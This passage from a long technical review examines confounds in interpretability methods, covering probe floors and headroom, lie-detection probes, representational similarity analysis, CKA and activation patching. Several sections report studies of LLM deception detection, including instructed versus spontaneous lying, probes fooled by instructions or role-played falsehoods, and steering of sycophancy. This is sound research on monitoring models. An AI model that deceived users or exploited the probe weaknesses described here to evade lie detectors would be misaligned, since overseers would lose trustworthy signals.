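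The problem was worse for restaurant reviews, where the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. For the Qwen probes statistically equivalent to the best one, rewriting only the comments on food shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap.

Klein also tested whether the problem comes from correlations in ordinary language or from the training set. In product reviews, words such as "not" and "never" are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while "I" and "my" are equally common in both. Klein built training sets in which one of these two properties agreed with the sentiment 90% of the time. Probes relied on the first-person words at least as much as on the negations (typical sensitivities were 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and 0.05 to 0.06 for negations). An accidental imbalance in the training set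 is therefore enough to create a confound, so researchers cannot dismiss a property just because it has no natural connection with the target.

Choosing the most accurate probe does not help, because the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Klein had more success choosing the probe with the best AUROC on mixed cases, in which the target and the nuisance disagree, such as male nurses and female surgeons. In the last column of the table, the selection also includes "erased" probes, which Klein trained after removing the estimated effect of the nuisance from the activations. All values in the table are nuisance sensitivities for Qwen2.5-7B.

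| Target / nuisance | Best overall AUROC | Best AUROC on mixed cases | Best on mixed cases, including erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Overall AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. Mixed cases are useful for choosing among probes that already do well overall, but they are not a sufficient test by themselves, because a probe that used only gender, with the sign reversed, would also rank them perfectly.

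Edits have their own confounds. Changing "not good" to "bad" removes a negation, but it also makes the opinion stronger. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits and flagged 12% to 22% as having changed the opinion or a fact, or broken the text. Swapping pronouns is much less likely to cause such problems, so the result for occupation and gender is the most convincing of the four.

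### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Nuisance edits require a researcher to name the nuisance property and change it cleanly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, starts instead from the floor, or how well a simple description of the input predicts the answer. The ceiling is the best that anyone could do with the full input, and the distance between the two is the headroom. Garg reports how much of the headroom a probe recovers:

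U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The score is accuracy for categories and R², the share of the variance the probe explains, for numerical targets. Suppose a probe for the locations of places around the world reaches an R² of 0.91, while the spelling of their names alone gives 0.61. With a ceiling of 1, U is 0.30/0.39, or 0.77. If spelling alone gave 0.90, U for the same probe would be only 0.01/0.10, or 0.10.

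When the data change, a probe's score can fall because the ceiling has fallen, even if the network represents the quantity as well as before. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, a task in which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, a probe's R² for a quantity the network needs fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

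Nobody can calculate the ceiling for a language model's knowledge of cities, so Garg sets it to 1 for published probes. This can make a positive U too low but not too high. A better text classifier, however, might raise the floor and reduce U. The results for published probes are therefore approximate and depend on which simple description the researcher chooses.

### Four published claims against the floor

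**Places and dates.** In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 models as they processed names. The probes predicted the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events. Garg's floor uses only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. These counts can be highly informative about location, because names from the same region resemble each other and some entries include the name of a state.

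| Names | Floor (R²) | Llama-2-7B (R²) | Llama-2-70B (R²) | Headroom recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Films, books and songs | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

The claim holds up for the world and the United States, where the activations contain much more than spelling can explain, but not for New York City, where the names often include boroughs and numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but a larger model could also make better use of those cues.

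A model that knows only which country each place is in could give a probe most of the information it needs to estimate coordinates, so beating the floor does not show that the model has a map, even at the scale of the world. A floor based on spelling does not rule out this possibility, because a place's country is a fact about the place, not a property of its name. Gurnee and Tegmark recognised the problem and tested probes on whole regions that they had left out of the probes' training.

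**Othello boards.** In the board game Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's colour. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves and reported in 2022 that probes could read the board state from its activations. Garg's floor uses a record of who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores flips. It correctly classifies 80% of squares as black, white or empty, compared with 46% for always choosing the most common answer.

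A linear probe for black, white and empty squares reaches 74%, which is below the floor. A nonlinear probe reaches 89%, or 45% of the headroom. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe reaches 99% against a floor of 81%, or 92% of the headroom.

The claim that the network tracks the board therefore holds, and in a stronger form than the original linear probe could support. Garg confirmed this with a different comparison, training one linear probe on the record of placed discs and another on that record plus the activations. Adding the activations did not improve accuracy for black and white, but it raised accuracy for "mine" and "theirs" by 18 percentage points. The linear black-and-white probe failed because of the choice of labels, since the activations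 do contain information about flips. A floor that included a rough guess about flips would be higher, but another explanation is unlikely when the probe reaches 99% accuracy.

**Truth.** Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that language models represent whether a statement is true along a linear direction. On most of their sets of statements, a classifier trained only on the wording predicts truth with close to chance accuracy. But it reaches 97% to 99% on the two sets that compare numbers, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". It can learn, for instance, that a statement beginning with a high number and "is larger than" is usually true. A probe's high accuracy within those two sets is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

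Transfer to a different subject is a much harder test for a wording classifier. Garg trained one on the two sets of number comparisons and tested it on translations of Spanish words. It scored 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. When trained on cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the wording classifier scored 50% and the probes 96% and 99%. These are the most informative of the four cases, because wording that helps with numbers doesn't help with Spanish.

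The choice of training set still matters. A probe that Marks and Tegmark trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% on "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 50%, so the 7% means the smaller model's probe had learned something that reverses between the two sets, such as whether the higher number comes first. When a probe is trained on both sets, that property no longer predicts which statements are true. The evidence supports a truth direction that researchers can find with balanced training statements, but it does not show that every accurate truth probe has found it.

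**User attributes.** In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues reported that Llama-2-Chat builds an internal model of its user. They used probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations.

| Attribute | Floor from wording | Probe, after a question about the user | Probe, at the end of the user's message |
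|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

None of these probes is clearly more accurate than a classifier trained on the wording. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, and the models wrote that attribute into the text. The wording classifier also relied partly on the writing style of the model that played the user. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 76–90% for the three attributes that allowed this test.

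This is the only one of the four cases in which the text explains nearly the whole result, but that does not refute the claim. The floor is 98%, so the probe's accuracy could barely exceed it even if the model represented its user in detail. Testing the claim would require conversations whose wording predicts the answer much less accurately.

### When the instruction to lie gives the answer away

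Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a language model is lying, but critics warned early of possible confounds. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels. Their method pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and looks for a property that holds for exactly one of the two. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that many properties besides truth meet this condition. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each text, the method often found a direction that distinguished the two words. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements failed on the same statements with "not" inserted. Later researchers therefore included negations in the training set, as in the cases above.

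In lie detection, the instruction to lie is another confound. Models seldom lie about simple facts unless asked to, so researchers usually instruct them to lie. A probe can then separate the honest answers from the lies by detecting the instruction.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario, a fact, and a question about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive without telling it to, and another language model judged whether it had deceived.

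The clearest comparison uses probes that classify answers as honest, fabricated or omissions, because Luikham trained and tested all of them on the model's response. The table gives the share of each kind of answer that these probes classified correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
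| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

Probes trained on instructed deception classified further examples of it perfectly, but misclassified most spontaneous deception as honesty or as the wrong kind of deception. This would be expected if they had partly learned to detect the instruction, which the spontaneous prompts lack. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had no such instruction to learn from, and they transferred well.

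The gap was smaller for probes that only separated honest from deceptive answers. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception, and the best probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. The figures are not directly comparable because Luikham trained the 89% probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At that point the activations can reflect the instruction or an intention to follow it, but not a lie. The probe's success on spontaneous answers suggests that the two kinds of deception share something more than an instruction. Their directions also overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.52, against about 0.01 by chance. These results come from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote.

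### A stress test for lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether earlier probes could recognise falsehoods when a model plays a character who believes them. They used 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered questions such as whether the Moon landing took place on a film set, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. After checks by a language model and a person, 8,916 answers remained.

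In the data for the earlier probes, every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt. The prompt alone therefore predicts the label perfectly, which in Garg's terms leaves no headroom. Most of the probes seemed to work, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B, but they could have been detecting the prompt. To remove this cue, the researchers placed both true and false answers after the character prompt and ran the probes again.

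They also built three tests for other confounds, and in each one truth conflicts with one other property. In the compliance test, one prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank the correct answer "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, above the incorrect "[11]", which follows it. The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes.

| What the training examples contrast | Own prompt for each answer | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
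|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill RepE) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive, then "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts after the same request (Marks/Bürger Lie) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
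| True and false answers to the same prompt (Cundy) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer incorrectly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two earlier probes whose accuracy barely changed under a shared prompt had been trained on true and false answers to identical prompts. The probes whose accuracy fell below chance had been trained on examples in which an instruction revealed the answer. This supports the idea that those probes were partly detecting the instruction, although the training sets also differ in size, subject and format.

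Losing a cue should only bring a probe down to 0.5, so scores below chance need a further explanation. After a flat-earther prompt, the true answer is both less likely and contrary to the prompt. A probe that gives higher honesty scores to likely or obedient answers will therefore rank the falsehood higher. The compliance test seems to confirm this, because every earlier probe but one ranked the obedient wrong answer above the correct one. The exception scored 0.000 on another of the three tests, so its success on compliance is not evidence that it detects truth.

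Compliance cannot be the whole explanation, however. The probe trained on answers to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, but still reached 0.901 when true answers went against the character prompt, so obeying a formatting instruction and staying in character evidently affect this probe differently.

von Klinski and colleagues designed their new probe to avoid these confounds. Its training set includes questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that some true answers are disobedient and unlikely. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because the training set deals with that very confound. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since it had not trained on them, and it stayed at 0.900 or above on all three models.

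It is also debatable what the probes should detect. Lying usually means saying something you believe to be false, so a model playing a flat-earther is not clearly lying. The researchers instead define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, reasoning that false statements can harm users whatever the reason. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails by this definition, but it may still be detecting something real about the character.

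The list of confounds is probably incomplete. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. This failure must come from some property other than likelihood, the character's stated belief, or obedience to a format.

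## Representational similarity analysis and the similarity already present in the stimuli

Unlike a probe, which looks for one property that the researcher has labelled in advance, representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no labels. It measures how similar a system's responses to each pair of stimuli are, then compares these similarities between two systems. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which voxel in a brain scan, or which neuron in a monkey corresponds to which voxel in a person. Comparing similarities makes this correspondence unnecessary. But stimuli can resemble each other in many ways at once, so a match between two systems may come from similarities already present in the stimuli.

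### From responses to a matrix

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes representational similarity analysis as a three-step method in which the researcher first records a response pattern for each stimulus, such as a list of voxel readings or network activations.

Next, the researcher measures how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, which gives 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. This measure ignores the overall strength of a response, so the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a dissimilarity of 0 although the second is twice as strong. The results go into a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each stimulus.

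Finally, the researcher correlates the values in one system's matrix with the values for the same pairs in the other's. Many studies use a rank correlation, which is high whenever the pairs are in roughly the same order in both matrices.

A set of 92 pictures gives 92 × 91/2, or 4,186 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each picture appears in 91 of them. Researchers therefore shuffle the stimulus labels of one matrix many times and count how often the shuffled matrix matches the other matrix at least as well as the unshuffled one does.

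### Four stimuli that cannot separate shape from category

Suppose the stimuli are two round animals (a hedgehog and a ladybird) and two long tools (a screwdriver and a paintbrush). One system responds only to shape and another only to category. Each system's responses have a dissimilarity of 0 for two stimuli it does not distinguish and 1 for two it does. The first three rows of the table cover these four stimuli. The remaining rows show the pairs that appear when the researcher adds a long animal (a snake) and a round tool (a tape measure).

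| Pair | Number of pairs | Shape-only system | Category-only system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog and ladybird | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Screwdriver and paintbrush | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round animal and long tool | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Snake and round animal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Snake and long tool | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tape measure and round animal | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tape measure and long tool | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Snake and tape measure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

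With the original four stimuli, the two matrices are identical, so their correlation is 1, although the systems share no features. A brain area that matched one system would match the other equally well. With all six stimuli, the correlation is −0.11. As with the apples, adding more stimuli of the original kinds would not have distinguished the two systems.

### Separating candidate matrices

The safest remedy is to choose stimuli for which the candidate matrices are unrelated, as Bracci and Op de Beeck did with their 54 pictures crossing shape and category. This works only if the researcher has thought of the right candidates and measured them well.

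Researchers who cannot choose their stimuli so freely often build another matrix from a simple model of the image and treat it as a rival explanation, which sometimes fits the data very well. Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, showed people 24 computer-generated faces and compared several models of the fusiform face area. A model in which neurons encode how a face differs from an average face explained the responses better than one in which neurons prefer particular faces. But a model that only filtered the images for edges at different scales and orientations did about as well as the better of these two.

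The rival matrix may also correlate with the matrix of interest. In *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a matrix from a model of early visual processing correlated at 0.56 with a matrix based on participants' behaviour, across eight categories of picture. A brain area that matches one matrix will therefore tend to match the other.

Partial correlation estimates how well two matrices match after removing what a third one predicts. Suppose a brain area's matrix B has a correlation of 0.50 with a category matrix C and 0.60 with a visual matrix V, and C and V have a correlation of 0.56. The partial correlation between B and C is

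(r_BC − r_BV·r_CV) / √((1 − r_BV²)(1 − r_CV²)) = (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.56) / √(0.64 × 0.69) ≈ 0.25

so about half of the original correlation remains.

Variance partitioning uses the same information to divide up the explained variance. Here the category matrix alone explains 25% of the variance in B, the visual matrix alone explains 36%, and the two together explain 40%. Category therefore uniquely explains 4 percentage points, and visual similarity uniquely explains 15. The remaining 21 points are shared, and the analysis cannot attribute them to one property or the other.

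Both methods assume that the effects of the two properties add linearly and that the visual matrix captures the visual similarity the area responds to. The second assumption is easy to violate. Suppose an area responds only to shape, and true shape similarity correlates 0.56 with category. If the researcher's shape matrix correlates only 0.8 with true shape, and its errors are unrelated to category, the partial correlation between the area and category is still about 0.38. A researcher who reported this as a category effect "controlling for shape" would make a spurious concept claim.

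### A network that looks at one pixel

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue that such confounds could explain some well-known matches between neural networks and brains. A nuisance property that differs between categories confounds RSA only if it also makes the same categories similar to each other as the target property does. Dujmović and colleagues call this a second-order confound.

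In their simplest simulation, two systems receive points on a plane. In one, the similarity of two responses depends on the distance between the points, and in the other it depends on the angle between them at the origin. When the researchers drew the points from clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two systems had very similar matrices, because the clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin. When they gave the same systems points from clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), the matrices matched poorly, because these clusters are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin.

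A second simulation used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on the photographs in the usual way and measured how dissimilar its responses to the ten classes were. They added a single coloured pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended on the class, and trained other networks on the altered photographs. In one version, they placed the pixels close together for classes that had produced similar responses in the first network.

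The networks trained with the pixel classified the altered photographs perfectly but performed near chance when the pixel was missing, so they had learned almost nothing else about the pictures. Yet on the altered photographs, the network trained with specially placed pixels matched the ordinary network about as well as two ordinary networks match each other. The match was much weaker when the pixels were in unrelated positions.

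The same procedure worked with recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex. Here the researchers used 3,200 images from eight categories and a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. A network that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' responses as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

In both simulations, the researchers had used one system's matrix to place the confound, and an accidental confound would seldom fit so well. Their last simulation partly addresses this objection. It used the 92 pictures from an earlier comparison of human and monkey visual cortex. The pictures form a hierarchy, with faces and bodies grouped as animate and the rest divided into natural and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels by hand to follow this hierarchy, without looking at the brain data. A network trained on these pixels matched human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did,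 while one trained on randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well.

This makes a second-order confound more plausible in practice, because many properties follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship. The simulations show that two very different features can produce matching matrices. As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that a second-order confound caused any published match. The monkeys and people had seen the original pictures, without the pixels or patches, so the simulations also do not show that the brain and the network were responding to the same confound.

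Confound regression and counterbalancing can only control for properties that researchers have identified, so Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on more varied stimuli and running controlled experiments on the properties that matter to the conclusion. They also recommend using stimuli, like the snake and the tape measure above, for which rival models make different predictions.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* applies a similar criticism to interpretability. It reports that standard measures of alignment cannot show whether two networks share circuits or only produce the same overall output.

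The first simulation shows that two systems can have matching similarity matrices for one set of stimuli and not for another, so a match supports conclusions only about the stimuli tested. This is true even if, as one could argue, a representation is nothing more than its pattern of similarities. On that view, two systems with the same matrix do represent the tested stimuli in the same way, whatever features they use. A researcher who wants to know whether an area responds to shape or category would still need other evidence.

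### Centered kernel alignment and random networks

Researchers who compare two neural networks often use centered kernel alignment (CKA). Like RSA, it compares matrices with one row and one column per input, but these usually contain similarities instead of dissimilarities. In the common linear version, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their activations, meaning the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Let K be one network's matrix and L the other's. The method centres each matrix so that every row and column averages zero, then computes

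CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

with the sums running over all cells. The result is 1 if the centred matrices are identical apart from scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. According to *System identification of neural systems* (2023), linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA under certain conditions, so it is not surprising that the two methods share a weakness.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this weakness with the image-recognition network ResNet-18. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to all its weights, and compared first-layer activations for 20 CIFAR-10 photographs. The CKA was 0.99 between the random networks but only 0.95 between the original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10, even though the second pair should have much more in common.

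Even a random first layer tends to produce similar activations for photographs with similar pixels, so the similarities among the photographs carry over to both random networks. The score is calculated correctly, but it does not show that the networks have learned similar things.

Cui and colleagues' correction applies confound regression to each network's matrix. The confound is a third matrix, K⁰, which contains the similarities of the inputs themselves:

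corrected K = K − α·K⁰, with α = Σ K⁰_ij·K_ij / Σ (K⁰_ij)²

Suppose three pairs of pictures have input similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the network's similarities for them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Then α is 1.14 and the remainders are −0.01, 0.04 and −0.03, so the network has added little to the similarities it received. Computing a corrected CKA also requires turning each matrix of remainders back into a valid similarity matrix by removing its negative eigenvalues and rescaling it. The correction reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.43 for the random networks and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the trained networks.

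In a larger test, they trained 50 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and compared each with a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They also compared pairs of random networks, made by adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling those weights. The table shows how many of the 50 trained pairs scored significantly higher than the random pairs. Blocks are groups of layers, numbered from the input.

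| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction has a large effect in blocks 3 and 4 but almost none after that. Cui and colleagues suggest that the networks really differ in their later blocks, because the two collections contain different classes of picture. They also acknowledge that a linear adjustment may not capture how later layers transform the similarity of the inputs. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead of the input's helped identify trained networks in later blocks, but it discards everything earlier layers contributed.

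The gain also depends on what the researcher wants to predict. When Cui and colleagues retrained a language model on data in four languages, the corrected score agreed well with how similar the languages' texts were (a rank correlation of 0.92), while ordinary CKA tended to put them in the wrong order (−0.36), though four languages are a small sample. For networks tested on distorted photographs, the correction hardly improved predictions of which networks would perform alike. It raised the average correlation between dissimilarity and difference in accuracy only from 0.139 to 0.145.

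The correction removes similarity in pixel values, which differs from similarity in shape. Moving a drawing of a snake slightly changes many pixels but leaves its shape intact. Subtracting pixel similarity would therefore not reliably separate shape from category in the four-stimulus example. It may also remove real structure in the network's representations, since producing similar activations for pictures that look alike may help a trained network perform its task.

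The correction has not become a standard part of CKA. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) lists CKA among the most widely used measures of similarity between networks. *MIPIC* (2026) and *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) both define it in its original form, which does not adjust for the inputs. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) uses Cui and colleagues' corrected version and cites their result on random networks as the reason. These papers are too few to estimate how often researchers apply the correction, but they show that a paper can still present plain CKA as an ordinary measure of similarity four years after the problem became known. A simple safeguard would be to report the score for a pair of random networks on the same inputs, so that readers can see how much of the similarity requires no learning.

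### When equivalent codes have different matrices

Random networks show that systems with little in common can have similar matrices. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe the opposite problem, in which two systems have different matrices even though they contain the same information and can perform the same tasks.

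In their example, four neurons with preferred directions spaced 90° apart respond to directions around a circle. A neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if that angle is more than 90°. The two codes below differ only in that the preferred directions in code B are rotated by 45°.

| Stimulus | Code A (neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180°, 270°) | Code B (neurons prefer 45°, 135°, 225°, 315°) |
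|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

Both codes contain complete information about the direction. A later stage can work out any direction on the circle from two numbers, which it gets by subtracting each neuron's response from that of the opposite neuron. But the similarity between the responses to 0° and 90° is 0 in code A and 0.5 (0.71 × 0.71) in code B. For these four stimuli, the CKA between the codes is 0.82 instead of 1.

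For a rotation of φ degrees, the similarity of neighbouring stimuli is sin φ · cos φ, which rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as φ goes from 0° to 90°. The matrix changes because rotating the preferred directions changes the angles between response patterns, which a rotation of the patterns themselves would preserve.

Matching the stimuli cannot solve this problem, because the four directions are already evenly spaced, equal in strength and identical for both codes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that Cui and colleagues' correction does not solve it either. In this example, the centred matrix for code B is exactly half of the centred matrix for the inputs, so the regression removes all of it. Part of the matrix for code A remains, but the corrected CKA between the two is undefined because code B's matrix is now zero.

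Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such codes are equally useful for any task that respects the symmetry of the stimuli, meaning that no direction is special and errors count equally in every direction. The result still holds for common kinds of neural noise. It doesn't hold if, for example, an animal needs to distinguish upright objects from tilted ones more precisely than it distinguishes other angles. A researcher may also care that each stimulus activates one neuron in code A and two in code B, even when the codes are equally useful.

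The effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added, if each still responds to half of the circle. When the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the similarity between directions 90° apart, relative to a stimulus's similarity to itself, can vary by

(2/n)·tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for four neurons, about 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for 16. Large networks can still show the effect, because a network with many units may use only a few distinct ones. In some simulations, training aligned 15 neurons into four groups, with the neurons in each group sharing a preferred direction. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of the 15. The effect is also larger when neurons respond to a narrower range of directions, and suppressing it takes many more neurons when the stimuli vary in more ways.

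To test the effect with images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The networks settled on different offsets, like codes A and B. Their reconstruction errors had no clear relation to the offset (r = 0.03), but the CKA between two networks fell sharply as the difference between their offsets grew (r = −0.91). Someone who saw only the CKA scores might have concluded that the networks had learned different solutions.

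The evidence from larger networks is more limited. In three standard image-recognition models, CKA also changed when Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth shifted the starting angle of a series of rotated pictures. But these models were trained on photographs in which some orientations are more common than others, so the responses before and after the shift may not be equally useful for recognizing images. The researchers present this result only as proof that the matrices can change, and do not claim to know how often the problem affects published comparisons.

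A measure that ignored the offset would solve the problem, but designing one requires knowing the symmetry in advance, which is rarely possible for photographs or text. Without one, researchers can still test the systems' behavior as well as compare their matrices. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that networks often had similar accuracy even when their representational similarity was low. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), researchers trained small networks to compute known pairs of features, so they knew which networks had the same task. RSA scores depended on more than the number of features two networks shared, because the networks represented some features more strongly than others.

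## Interventions on activations: do they make matched stimuli unnecessary?

Probes and similarity matrices only describe a network's activations, so a confound in the stimuli may explain the results. An intervention seems to avoid this problem. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing one activation in one layer on the second run, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Neuroscientists cannot do this, because stimulating a patch of cortex affects many neurons at once and an animal is never in exactly the same state twice. Since both network runs use the same text, length, vocabulary and topic are identical, and there appears to be nothing left to match.

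This argument is correct about whether an activation affects the output. It does not settle what the activation represents, because the new value comes from the difference between two sets of texts in steering, and from a second prompt in activation patching. The "ripeness" direction from the unbalanced apples, for example, also contained most of the colour response. Suppose a network recommends eating an apple only because of its colour. Adding the "ripeness" direction will reliably produce more recommendations, while adding a random direction of the same length will probably do very little. The experiment would look like causal proof that the network uses ripeness.

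Badly matched texts can also make an intervention fail. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selects SAE features that are active more often on target prompts than on comparison prompts, then steers with them. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the target prompts were multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used ordinary web or encyclopaedia text for comparison, steering had no effect on sycophancy, because the selection could no longer separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format. Close matching mattered less on a second task, based on toxic text, where unrelated comparison text still gave similar steering vectors and similar behaviour.

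### One sentence and several comparison prompts

Researchers who use activation patching began matching their prompts early, since the method already needs a second prompt. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is the indirect object, Mary, and the model gives the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of such sentences. The paper traces most of this behaviour to a circuit, or set of connected components, made up of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name is repeated, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

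Wang and colleagues switched off a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences that contained three unrelated names. Averaging removes only the information that varies across the sentences being averaged. If they had used the original sentences, which all repeat a name, the average would have kept the information that a name is repeated. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the head's information about grammar.

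*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several comparison prompts for a similar text, which begins "John and Mary went to the store" and then describes John giving away some milk. The table includes three of these prompts and adds one that changes only the order of the first two names.

| Names in order | Answer | Position of the answer | Difference from the original |
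|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (original) | Mary | second | |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | first | answer's name and position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | second | answer's name |
| Mary, John, John | Mary | first | answer's position |
| John, Mary, Alice | none | | whether a name is repeated |

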